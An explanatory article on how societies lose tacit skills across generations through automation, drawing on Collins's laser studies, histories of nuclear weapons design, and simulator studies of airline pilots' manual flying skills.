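# Intergenerational loss of tacit skills and knowledge through dependence on automation

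## What tacit skill is and how a generation can lose it

Intergenerational skill loss through automation occurs when a society hands a task to machines and, some decades later, nobody is left who can do it or teach it. People worry about this with airline pilots, who spend much of a flight supervising an autopilot, and more recently with doctors, programmers and schoolchildren who work with AI. The parts of a skill at risk are those missing from written instructions, since a competent reader can relearn a fully documented procedure even after a century of disuse.

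Explicit knowledge is knowledge recorded in words, drawings, data or code, which people can copy without its author. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in doing something but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. Some of it would be easy to write down, as in an example from *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007), which uses much the same definitions. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information for making centrifuges, yet a significant number of the machines destroyed themselves. Technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and a trace of sweat was enough to unbalance a rotor spinning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. One line in a manual would have prevented the problem, but the engineers lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks finding the cause.

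### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit skill started at the hard end of the range, with skills people cannot put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell." His standard example was the cyclist, who knows how to stay upright but cannot say how, and who may ride perfectly well with an entirely wrong theory of it.

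Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, also explained why the cyclist cannot put his skill into words. Someone performing a skill attends to the whole performance and relies on many small muscular acts without attending to them. Polanyi called these two kinds of awareness focal and subsidiary, and argued that a person cannot have both of the same thing at once. A rider who concentrated entirely on the separate movements would stop being able to ride. An observer can identify some of the movements by filming and measuring them, but Polanyi thought such studies always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the separate movements must still discover how to combine them. However good the instructions, the teacher cannot tell him how to do this, and he has to work it out by his own effort. Polanyi saw the same limit in medicine, where a textbook lists the symptoms of a disease but the student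 learns to recognise them at the bedside, by practising under a teacher.

Polanyi often wrote as if tacit knowledge always needs a master and an apprentice. The philosopher J. C. Nyíri disagreed. In *Tradition and Practical Knowledge*, Nyíri (1988) noted that he had learned to ride a bicycle without a master, by watching other people and practising despite many falls. He believed that if the custom of handing down knowledge lapsed, people could still put some of it into words, with some inconvenience, but the rest would disappear along with the custom. This distinction matters more for whether the next generation keeps a skill than whether the skill is tacit. Cycling is a reassuring case because learners discover every mistake at once and suffer only a bruise, whereas a doctor who misreads a scan may not hear about it for years, if ever.

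### The laser that nobody built from the papers

The best-known evidence that contact matters is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a study by the sociologist Harry Collins of how the TEA laser spread. A Canadian defence laboratory had first run this new type of gas laser in 1968 and announced it in early 1970. Someone who had built one before could assemble the simpler version in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them and later visited the North American laboratories where the technique had originated.

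Much had been published about the laser by then. Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had got it working. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Intermediaries who understood the design but had never built the laser were no help. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone like this, who "had all the particulars", and both failed.

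Part of the reason was that the builders did not know which details of their own lasers mattered. One group succeeded because of the inductance of its transformer, which everyone at the time thought insignificant. A source laboratory gave out equations for the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. The explicit information was therefore misleading as well as incomplete, because it led people to attempt precision they did not need.

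This is a small study of one device, and Collins said he had picked a field unusually well suited to his argument. Some of what laboratories learned through visits was secret rather than tacit, because competing laboratories withheld details from their publications. Collins did not claim that building the laser from the literature was impossible. A British defence laboratory and a French one had been at most six months behind the Canadians on a more advanced version, which suggests that capable groups could have succeeded on their own. The study is good evidence that the skill normally spread through contact, but because every laboratory in it had someone to call, it is much weaker evidence of what people can manage when no one is left to ask.

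A later case suggests how long a lack of contact can delay people. Physicists in Moscow had measured how slowly a sapphire crystal stops vibrating, and for about twenty years no Western group matched their figures. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, blamed missing tacit knowledge for at least part of the delay; Western doubts about the Russian results also played a role. A Glasgow group got a comparable reading in June 1999, after visiting Moscow and with a Moscow physicist working beside them. One of the Glasgow team learned the skill and then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

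Collins used the case to classify the reasons why knowledge stays unwritten. Sometimes people conceal it or a journal has no space for it, which better documentation would fix. Sometimes the expert and the novice focus on different variables, so the expert doesn't think to mention something and the novice doesn't think to ask about it. Some things have to be pointed at or felt. Experts do other things out of habit, without realising that they make a difference. And perhaps nobody can spell out some knowledge at all, such as how to form a grammatical sentence in one's native language, and better documentation does not help with that kind.

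### Losing a skill and never getting it

A radiologist who has read scans unaided for twenty years and then reads them with AI for five may get worse at reading them alone. This is deskilling, the decline of a skill through lack of use. A trainee who starts with the AI may never learn to read scans alone. This is never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, make the same distinction for medical training and add mis-skilling, in which the learner picks up a flawed version of the skill that passes for real learning.

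Deskilling and never-skilling need different evidence. Researchers can detect deskilling by testing the same person before and after they start using the machine. A never-skilled trainee has no earlier skill to measure, so researchers have to compare them with trainees who learned without the machine, and those may be hard to find once everyone uses it. Deskilling by itself ends with the careers of the people it affects, but never-skilling also removes the people who would have taught the next group. If a workplace's experts keep their skills while its newcomers learn none, its performance can look fine until the experts leave.

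### The chain of loss

A whole generation loses a skill by relying on a machine only if several things go wrong in sequence, and the loss can be avoided at each step.

1. A machine takes over the task. It may take only part, and leave people the part that keeps the skill alive.
2. People practise less. An employer can prevent this by scheduling work with the machine off.
3. Experts lose the skill, or novices never learn it. But some skills survive long disuse, and novices may learn in a simulator what they no longer learn on the job.
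4. The remaining experts retire. A few trained successors are enough to stop the loss here.
5. The records prove insufficient. Where the missing item is a pair of gloves, they need not be.
6. Rebuilding is slow or fails. With money, surviving examples and quick feedback on mistakes, it may succeed.

The whole chain is therefore less likely than any one step of it. If each of the five later steps had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before (an invented figure), the chain, once begun, would reach its end about one time in three. This is only partly reassuring, because one cause can make several steps more likely at once. For example, while a machine works well, an organisation has little reason to pay for practice, successors or records.

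The third step can also go wrong in a way that is easy to miss. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts, and each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert she worked for. Production takes $N$ units of routine work. Machines do $I$ of them, so each producing expert hires $N-I$ novices. There are as many novices as experts, so only the best $1/(N-I)$ of experts have novices. If $N-I$ is 4, the top quarter of experts train the whole next generation. If automating more of the routine work lowers $N-I$ to 2, the top half train it.

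Output rises immediately because the machines do the routine work better than novices. Every novice still has a job and gets hands-on practice, but the average teacher is worse, so skill improves more slowly from one generation to the next. Ide also describes the opposite case, in which machines free so much of the best experts' time that they take on more novices and skill spreads faster. The model contains no data on which case is happening, and even in the first case skill still grows rather than disappearing. It is useful as a warning that counting only entry-level jobs would miss the slowdown.

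Mackenzie and Spinardi argued in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the world could uninvent nuclear weapons. If the designers died without successors, their knowledge would die too, and anyone who wanted it back would have to go through something like the original invention. Their evidence comes from countries that started with good records. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists set out to copy it with Stalin's full backing and needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the first one. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the original. A good part of the Soviet delay came from making plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so missing know-how doesn't explain all of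 it. Both countries did get their bomb, so the history suggests that rebuilding from documents can be about as slow as inventing, but not that it is impossible.

The loss of a tacit skill need not begin with a machine. Cattani, Dunbar and Shapira (2012), in *Value Creation and Knowledge Loss*, describe how Stradivari and Guarneri developed stronger-sounding violins in eighteenth-century Cremona, which musicians generally came to prize only in the nineteenth century. By then, makers who wanted to copy the instruments had to rediscover the tacit knowledge behind them. Many players still say that makers have recovered only part of that knowledge or none of it, while today's makers say they can copy the instruments.

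The same goes for two of the most cited modern examples, Fogbank, a material used in American nuclear warheads, and the hardware of the Apollo Moon programme. In both cases the trouble came from halted production rather than automation. These examples are evidence about the later links of the chain, when the experts have gone and people have to work from the records. Evidence from aviation and AI bears on the earlier links, which are whether practice falls, whether experts decline and whether newcomers learn. An argument from Fogbank to AI therefore combines evidence from different trades, and that inference needs its own defence.

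### Two tests

Whether a generation has lost a skill depends on two things. The first is whether its members can still do the task to an acceptable standard without the automated system. The second is whether they can rebuild the skill from records, surviving objects and new experiments once the people who had it are gone.

A skill can pass one test and fail the other. People who had only ever ridden self-balancing bicycles would fall off ordinary ones, so they would fail the first test. They would pass the second if Nyíri is right about how people learn to ride, because most of them would be cycling after a free week with an ordinary bicycle. A laboratory that had automated a delicate measurement like the one on sapphire, but had trained two young physicists to do it by hand, would pass the first test because they could carry on if the apparatus broke. It would fail the second because, if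 both of them left, their successors might face years of failed attempts even with the published papers in front of them.

Neither question can be answered until somebody sets a standard and a deadline. A hospital whose diagnostic software has gone down needs doctors who can read scans that afternoon, and recovering the skill in five years would not help. A government that wants to make a discontinued material again may be able to wait five years, provided the attempt works.

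## Finding out which knowledge exists only in people

To judge whether a skill would survive the loss of its experts, people have to know which parts of it are missing from the documents. One practical way to find out is to give the documents to capable outsiders and see whether they can get the result, which is roughly what happened by accident in Collins's laser study. The other is to ask practitioners where they rely on judgement they cannot state as a rule.

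Each method can reveal things that the other misses. When outsiders fail, the documents probably left something out, but the failure doesn't show what. It may be something easy to write down, such as an instruction to wear gloves. A practitioner can often name the missing step, but only if he has noticed that he does it.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used both methods to study nuclear weapons design. Their 1995 article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (also a chapter of MacKenzie's 1996 book *Knowing Machines*), sets out the full evidence for their claim that the world could lose the ability to make the bomb. Much of the relevant physics had been public for decades. If documents were enough, a country with the money and materials should have been able to follow them.

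### Countries that started from someone else's documents

The time a country takes to copy a nuclear weapon is a poor measure of the know-how it lacks, because that time also depends on how urgently its government wants the weapon and how fast it can produce the nuclear material. The Soviet Union and Britain both took longer to copy the American bomb than the Americans took to invent it, but MacKenzie and Spinardi refused for these reasons to draw any conclusion of the form "it takes so many years to design a weapon."

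The work that the copying teams had to repeat is more informative. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. By his account, the stolen description did little to reduce the experimental work, and his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

Besides its papers, Britain had more than twenty members of its wartime mission who had worked at Los Alamos, the American design laboratory. Some of them wrote a working manual from memory so that Britain could skip most of the labour. In 1944 planners expected the post-war atomic research establishment to have fewer than 400 staff, covering both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce, over 1,000 of them on weapons alone, and the design had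 drifted away from the one they set out to copy. The veterans could describe the finished object very clearly, but they had not worked on every part of it, and knowing what a component should be like was not enough for them to make it.

In a later case, American officials said that China had given Pakistan a complete, tested design. One official remarked that having a cookbook doesn't mean the first cake will come out right, and Pakistan reportedly still needed several years to master the design.

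The United States also created something close to a natural experiment in 1952, when it opened a second design laboratory at Livermore, California. Livermore's cleared staff could read whatever Los Alamos had written, but bad relations between the two laboratories made working face to face difficult. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, and one left the tower that had held the device still standing. These failures are weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than they would be if Livermore had been trying to repeat what Los Alamos had done. It had deliberately chosen a different approach, so ambition explains part of the failure.

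Some of the history suggests that tacit knowledge matters less than expected. The overseas programmes' first tests all seem to have worked, even though the Soviet Union, France and China had no extensive personal contact with an earlier successful team. Of the four countries that developed the hydrogen bomb after the United States, three moved on to it from the atomic bomb faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi took this as a sign that tacit knowledge matters less for the second step. That finding makes the method more credible, because it shows that comparing national programmes does not always turn up tacit knowledge.

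### What the designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. The two researchers had no security clearance and discussed only unclassified matters, so they asked how people worked rather than what the weapons contained.

The designers relied on very large computer programs to predict how a weapon would behave, but none thought the programs were sufficient. One said the programs accounted for 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. A prediction of a test's explosive energy counted as pretty good if it came within 25 per cent. Designers said they knew from experience which outputs to trust and which departures from the plan would matter.

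One of them had tried to turn this experience into a classified textbook and given up. "It's too dynamic," he told the interviewers. His failure is better evidence than the general remarks about design being an art, because he had tried to write the knowledge down. But it was only one attempt, and a better writer might have got further.

Interviewees thought a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the late-1980s figure at about seventy. Their disagreement suggests that even insiders lacked an agreed test of who had the skill.

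Judgement mattered in manufacturing too. When a part was nicked or scratched, the factory reported it to the laboratory, where a designer decided whether the flaw was important. Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system. One source said the documentation had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical product, and that factory workers learned to fill the gaps themselves.

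There is reason to distrust the designers' testimony, because governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and designers who said that their judgement depended on testing were also defending their jobs. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore looked at people with different interests. The minority of laboratory staff who favoured a test ban did not deny that tacit knowledge was important. The computing specialists had some reason to claim that their programs were adequate, but they did not, and several explained why the programs were inadequate. This check is good but incomplete, because all these people belonged to the same few institutions and may have shared the same beliefs about their craft. Most had also worked only on sophisticated weapons, and simpler ones may require less judgement.

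### A break of two generations

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this evidence that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense." After a long enough halt in design and production, even people with the old diagrams and surviving examples would have to reinvent the weapons rather than copy them.

They offered two generations as an illustration of a long enough break, not as a measurement. The figure is plausible because after about that long, nobody who had learned from a practitioner would be left. But no country has stopped for two generations and then tried again, so the history they collected can't confirm it.

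This argument has substantial qualifications. People who restarted the work would know that it could be done, which the original inventors did not. Similar knowledge mattered in France, where Britain's 1952 test weakened the belief that only a superpower could manage a nuclear weapons programme. Some of the relevant skill would also survive in civilian nuclear power and in other military engineering, and MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that somebody would find a cruder method requiring less skill. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes up the argument but allows for these limits, treating the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a whole system of materials, institutions and skills.

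### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 Livermore began an experiment that seems to contradict the argument. Its managers wanted to know whether another, unspecified country, the "Nth country," could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, they hired two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and asked them for a credible design based only on open literature, with unclassified computing support. Robert Selden joined in 1965 and Pipkorn left the following year.

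Few studies of tacit knowledge have guarded against unwritten communication as carefully as this one. The managers kept the physicists away from the laboratory's weapons experts. A committee supervised the physicists and communicated with them only in writing, because an expert's raised eyebrow could have revealed whether they were on the right track.

The work was supposed to last a year and took about three. In 1967 the physicists presented a final design that they thought was credible without a test. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them afterwards that the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang," of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

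The historian Alex Wellerstein thought the experiment proved rather little. *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) pointed out that censors had removed almost all of the official evaluation. In the fragments that remain, the reviewers doubted that the physicists had good reason to be so confident about how powerful the explosion would be. The only evidence Wellerstein found that the design was a success was Frank's remark, which reached the public decades later and second-hand. Documents that the National Security Archive has since published weaken this objection somewhat. They show that Frank told official audiences in the 1960s that the experiment had succeeded, and that a State Department notice called the design workable, though the grounds for that verdict remain secret.

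Wellerstein also noted that even a sound design would leave most of the job undone. The physicists never had to produce the material, make the parts or put them together, and the Soviet and British teams ran into much of their trouble at these stages. A paper design is evidence that people can recover the idea of a thing from the literature, but it doesn't show that they could make it or would have good reason to trust what they had made.

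The physicists were also unusual outsiders. Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it, and said that these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They had presumably absorbed a good deal of unwritten skill during their years of research training. They also knew that a bomb was possible and had two decades of published research to read.

The experiment still counts against a strong version of the tacit knowledge claim, which says that nobody can design such a weapon without an apprenticeship. It does not conflict much with the version MacKenzie and Spinardi defended, since they attributed most of the copying countries' difficulties to practical engineering. Frank seems to have held a similar view. He told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer understanding.

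### Designers after the end of testing

No single designer has all the judgement that goes into a weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi described this judgement as collective as well as individual. Newcomers learned it by working beside senior designers, and no design went into production until colleagues had reviewed it intensively.

The reports about scratched parts show that such knowledge can also be split between trades. A factory worker had to recognise that a scratch might matter, and a designer had to know what to make of the report. If the two stopped talking, the organisation could lose the ability to deal with scratches while both were still employed and competent, and counting experienced designers would not reveal the loss.

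Knowledge of this kind need not vanish when an old practice stops, because people may learn new things from whatever replaces it. The US nuclear weapons programme offers a partial test, as it has carried out no nuclear explosive tests since 1992. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), an audit for Congress, the laboratories now assess weapons with computer simulation, data from old tests and new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The government still judges that it does not need explosive tests to keep the weapons safe and effective.

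By 2011 the laboratories seemed to have learned a great deal from the new practice. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) reported wide agreement at a workshop that the laboratories knew significantly more about how the weapons operate than they had in the testing era. The participants included officials with an interest in saying so, but also independent scientists and experts from NGOs. So the end of testing does not seem to have started a simple decline in knowledge.

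Creating a new weapon, however, takes a different skill from understanding existing ones. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* quotes Linton Brooks, who headed the agency that runs the programme, as saying in 2005 that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service "could all be carried in one bus." Most of the designers among them were already eligible to retire. Someone who was thirty at the last test is now about sixty-four.

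MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind a more complete break than this, a halt in design and production. GAO counts five weapon modernisation programmes under way, so younger staff do get practice, but they lack the experience of making a prediction and having a full test prove it wrong.

In an earlier pause, the United States voluntarily stopped nuclear testing for about three years from 1958. Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to trust their computer predictions more during this time, especially younger staff after some of their senior colleagues had left. When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how weapons deteriorated with age. Today's scientists have vastly better computers and experiments, so it would be unfair to assume that they are making a similar mistake. But confidence also grew during the earlier pause, so their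 belief that they know more than their predecessors isn't enough to show that they do.

Some designers had expected this overconfidence. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that in 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss its future. One of them predicted that far too many people would be willing to certify new or modified weapons on very little data. Other specialists also seem to think that full tests teach things that are hard to learn otherwise. They warned that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and catch up in nuclear knowledge (Losey 2025, *Experts*).

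Manufacturing has gone less smoothly than the science. In November 2026 the United States regained the ability to make one specialised weapons material after 20 years without it, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026). A closed plant can cause such a gap as easily as a lost skill can. Either way, this manufacturing ability lapsed for two decades while scientists were learning more than ever, as one would expect if different groups of people hold different parts of the knowledge.

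The agency's planning shows how easily such an assessment can leave people out. GAO found that the agency had ranked 46 investments in scientific facilities in a 2024 plan for the next 20 years. The agency had also collected initial estimates of what its scientific workforce would need, but had not fully assessed them and had no plans to do so. GAO recommended a full assessment, and the agency has since outlined how it will respond.

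### An audit for unwritten knowledge

An organisation can use the same methods to find out what knowledge it would lose if its experienced people left. The steps below draw on the weapons studies and Collins's work, and would suit a foundry or a radiology department.

1. Pick one task, and agree in advance what counts as doing it acceptably and who will judge. The Nth Country physicists and their reviewers disagreed about how far to trust the design, and no amount of further paperwork could have settled it.

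2. Interview the people who do the work, and ask about particular occasions. When did they last depart from the instructions or overrule the software, and what would a newcomer have done? Include someone who learned the job recently, who will remember what the manual left out, and someone who has just retired. Watch them work as well, because experts overlook what they do by habit. They may also exaggerate if their jobs depend on being irreplaceable, so find a few people who would gain from the opposite answer.

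3. Ask whom people telephone when something doesn't fit, then interview the person at the other end. An audit confined to senior experts will miss the knowledge that lies in these calls, and will probably miss the shop floor altogether.

4. Give the documents to competent outsiders and have them carry out the task, under supervision if it is dangerous. A written plan is not enough. Let them ask questions only in writing and keep every question, since each one marks a possible gap in the documents. Their success may owe something to skills they brought from elsewhere, which would make the documents look better than they are. They may also fail for lack of time, money or materials, which would make the tacit part look larger than it is. Using several people with different backgrounds helps to separate these explanations.

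5. Correct the documents and try again with new people. If they too get stuck at the same place, with adequate time and equipment, that step is a good candidate for knowledge that somebody has to teach in person.

6. For each such step, count the people who can do it and compare the time until they retire with the time it takes to train a successor. If training takes ten years and the last two experts retire in eight, the organisation is already late.

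7. Repeat the practical trial every few years, and do not accept the staff's confidence as a substitute. Confidence can rise simply because nobody has checked the work for a while.

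## Measuring skill loss in working experts: airline pilots

Airline pilots' skills are much easier to measure than the judgement of weapons designers, which is hard to check without full nuclear tests. A researcher can put a pilot in a simulator, switch off the automation and record how far the aircraft strays from its path. Researchers therefore have some direct measurements of deskilling in working pilots, though fewer than one might expect after decades of concern.

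### What the machines took over

Pilots of older airliners read the instruments, decided what corrections the aircraft needed and made them by hand, while also tracking the aircraft's position and watching for faults. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes how separate systems took over these jobs. A flight director works out the control movements and displays them, and an autopilot and an autothrottle make them. A flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft along it and starts each new leg at the right moment. An alerting system detects many faults and recommends responses.

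Pilots still supervise the automation. They are supposed to check any new course the computer sets against a chart, and to check when it plans to begin the descent against their own rough calculation. Many airlines also let them turn the automation off occasionally to stay in practice.

Manual flying consists of at least three skills. Hand control means moving the controls so that the aircraft holds its course, height and speed. Instrument scanning means checking the instruments in a steady pattern and noticing when a reading drifts. The rest are mental skills, such as knowing where the aircraft is, remembering what comes next and diagnosing faults.

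These skills seem to decay at different speeds. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues took as their starting point, researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and then retested them. Their hand control and scanning held up surprisingly well, but their mental skills had deteriorated significantly. Airline pilots differ because they fly all the time and lose practice only in the parts of the job that are automated.

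### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Casner and colleagues recruited sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each. All said they had once received considerable training in flying on the basic instruments. Only two still practised this at least sometimes, and none practised navigating without the computer. In a simulator, the pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot gives up the landing and climbs away. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, from full automation to flying without the autopilot or flight director.

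They counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude. By that standard, the pilots had retained their hand control and scanning skills well. Flying the arrival without autopilot or flight director, they missed one of 48 course assignments and five of 48 altitudes, and the differences from automated flight were not statistically significant. They had more trouble with the missed approach, which happens fast. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds, compared with 2 of 32 in the other.

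The pilots did worse at navigation, where only one made no errors. With the flight management computer off, nearly all of them still knew how to tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but they lost their place in the procedure. Four read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and six then flew the wrong heading.

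The researchers also disabled the warnings for instrument faults, without telling the pilots, and then introduced three faults.

| Hidden fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
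| All airspeed readings false | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not investigate further. Five never checked the other altimeters, which were working, and all five left their assigned altitude. The airspeed fault was the most dangerous, because an aircraft that flies too slowly can stall, which means its wings no longer produce enough lift. Half of the pilots set off the stall warning four times or more, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling indications at their airline did no better than the rest.

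Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow along while the computer navigates. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked each pilot what kind of thing they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time with the computer on and 5 per cent with it off. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. That is a fairly strong link, but with sixteen pilots the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because years of daydreaming may have weakened these pilots' navigation, or weaker navigators may find it harder to concentrate.

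The study's main weakness is that nobody had recorded how well these pilots navigated when they were younger. The researchers inferred decay from the pilots' own reports of thorough early training. Some tests were also harder than others, and even a fully practiced pilot might struggle when every airspeed reading is false. The results are good evidence of which tasks these pilots could not reliably do without automation, but much weaker evidence of how far their skills had declined.

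### Long-haul and short-haul pilots

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) compared pilots who had different amounts of recent practice. A European airline's rostering department picked 126 of its pilots at random. This was better than asking for volunteers, because pilots who volunteer for a test of flying skill are likely to be good at it. Each pilot flew a simulated approach to Munich by hand, without an autopilot or flight director, in gusty wind and low cloud. They followed the instrument landing system, whose radio beams mark the ideal path to the runway.

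The short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and had made about 16 landings each in the previous 30 days. The long-haul pilots flew the larger A340 and had made two or three. A pilot's fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or years since flight school. The sample included captains and first officers from both fleets, which helps separate the effect of practice from that of age. The short-haul captains were on average nearly seven years older than the long-haul first officers but had made about seven times as many recent landings.

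*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a later analysis of the same flights, shows the size of the difference more clearly. Cockpit displays show deviation from the beam in units called dots. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, the most demanding part of the approach, the short-haul pilots' typical error was 0.12 to 0.18 of a dot, depending on the direction of the error and the pilot's style of correcting it. The long-haul pilots' typical error was about twice as large, at 0.24 to 0.41 of a dot. The two groups differed by roughly 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations, which is large.

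Pilots who make twice the error may still fly an acceptable approach. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, therefore offers a useful comparison against the licensing limit, a maximum deviation of one dot. It tested 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers, most of whom probably belonged to the same sample of 126. Seven of the captains (26 per cent) exceeded the limit at some point, compared with two of the first officers (7 per cent). The difference between such small counts may be partly due to chance, but the difference in typical error was much clearer, with an effect size of 0.73 sideways and 0.74 vertically on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers deliberately chose groups at opposite extremes of practice, so the effect would probably be smaller across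 all pilots.

The cause of the difference is uncertain. Some of it may come from the aircraft, because the A340 is more than four times as heavy as the A320, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike. Both fleets are also highly automated, and the groups clearly differed in how often they landed. A long-haul pilot would make few landings even in an aircraft with no autopilot. *Flying the Needles* is therefore good evidence that lack of practice goes with worse flying, but only indirect evidence for its subtitle's claim that flight deck automation erodes skill.

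### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Casner and colleagues found hand control mostly intact, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann found it eroded. Differences in measurement explain most of the conflict. In their 747 study, Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off course only when the needle had reached the end of its scale, so a long-haul pilot with a typical error of a third of a dot would have passed easily. Haslbeck and Hoermann recorded every small deviation, so they could detect a loss of precision long before it became a loss of control. Even Casner and colleagues described the hand-flying they saw as somewhat rusty.

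The 747 study was also unlikely to detect an effect of practice, because it had only two pilots who still practised on the basic instruments to compare with the other fourteen.

Together, the results suggest that pilots who stop practising lose fine precision but keep basic control for a long time. The Munich approach hardly tested their mental skills, because the beams showed the pilots where to go and all the instruments worked. An airline that used only this kind of test would learn that its long-haul pilots were less precise, but not whether they could recognise a false airspeed reading. Being unable to do that is probably more dangerous than being imprecise.

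### What two accidents can and cannot establish

A fault similar to the one in the 747 simulator had already led to a disaster. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 cruising over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall, and everyone on board died.

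Gaps in training and confusing cockpit signals fit the official findings on this accident at least as well as deskilling, the explanation people often give. The co-pilots had no training in hand-flying at high altitude, or in handling unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls only during basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and knowing what was coming. They could not have lost skills they had never learned. During the accident, the flight director's bars vanished and then reappeared in a position that may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning cut out whenever the measured speed fell very low, although the aircraft was still stalled. Other crews had taken similar stall warnings for false alarms.

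Asiana Airlines flight 214 is a better candidate. In July 2013 this Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in good visibility, killing three passengers. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the pilot wanted to descend faster but chose an autopilot mode that started a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust back to idle. This made the autothrottle stop controlling the speed, and none of the crew noticed. By 90 feet the aircraft had slowed to 110 knots, 27 below its proper approach speed, and could no longer climb away.

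*Operational Factors*, the NTSB's slides on the Asiana accident, describes the pilot as experienced but lacking critical flying skills. The airline's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The NTSB judged that if the pilot had flown the 777 by hand more in training, he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the board asked the airline for more manual flying.

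This is an informed judgement about what would have happened, and the investigators also listed other causes. The pilot misunderstood how the autothrottle worked, the crew were tired, and the captain supervising him was on his first flight as an instructor. The pilot had nearly 9,700 flying hours but only 33 in a 777, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was ‘very stressful’ before crash*. Some of his difficulty may have come from being new to the aircraft rather than from losing a skill.

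Investigators can often reconstruct, almost second by second, what a crew failed to do, but they can rarely show that the same pilots could have done it ten years earlier, because nobody gave them the same test then. Accident reports also tend to leave out crews who handled the same fault successfully.

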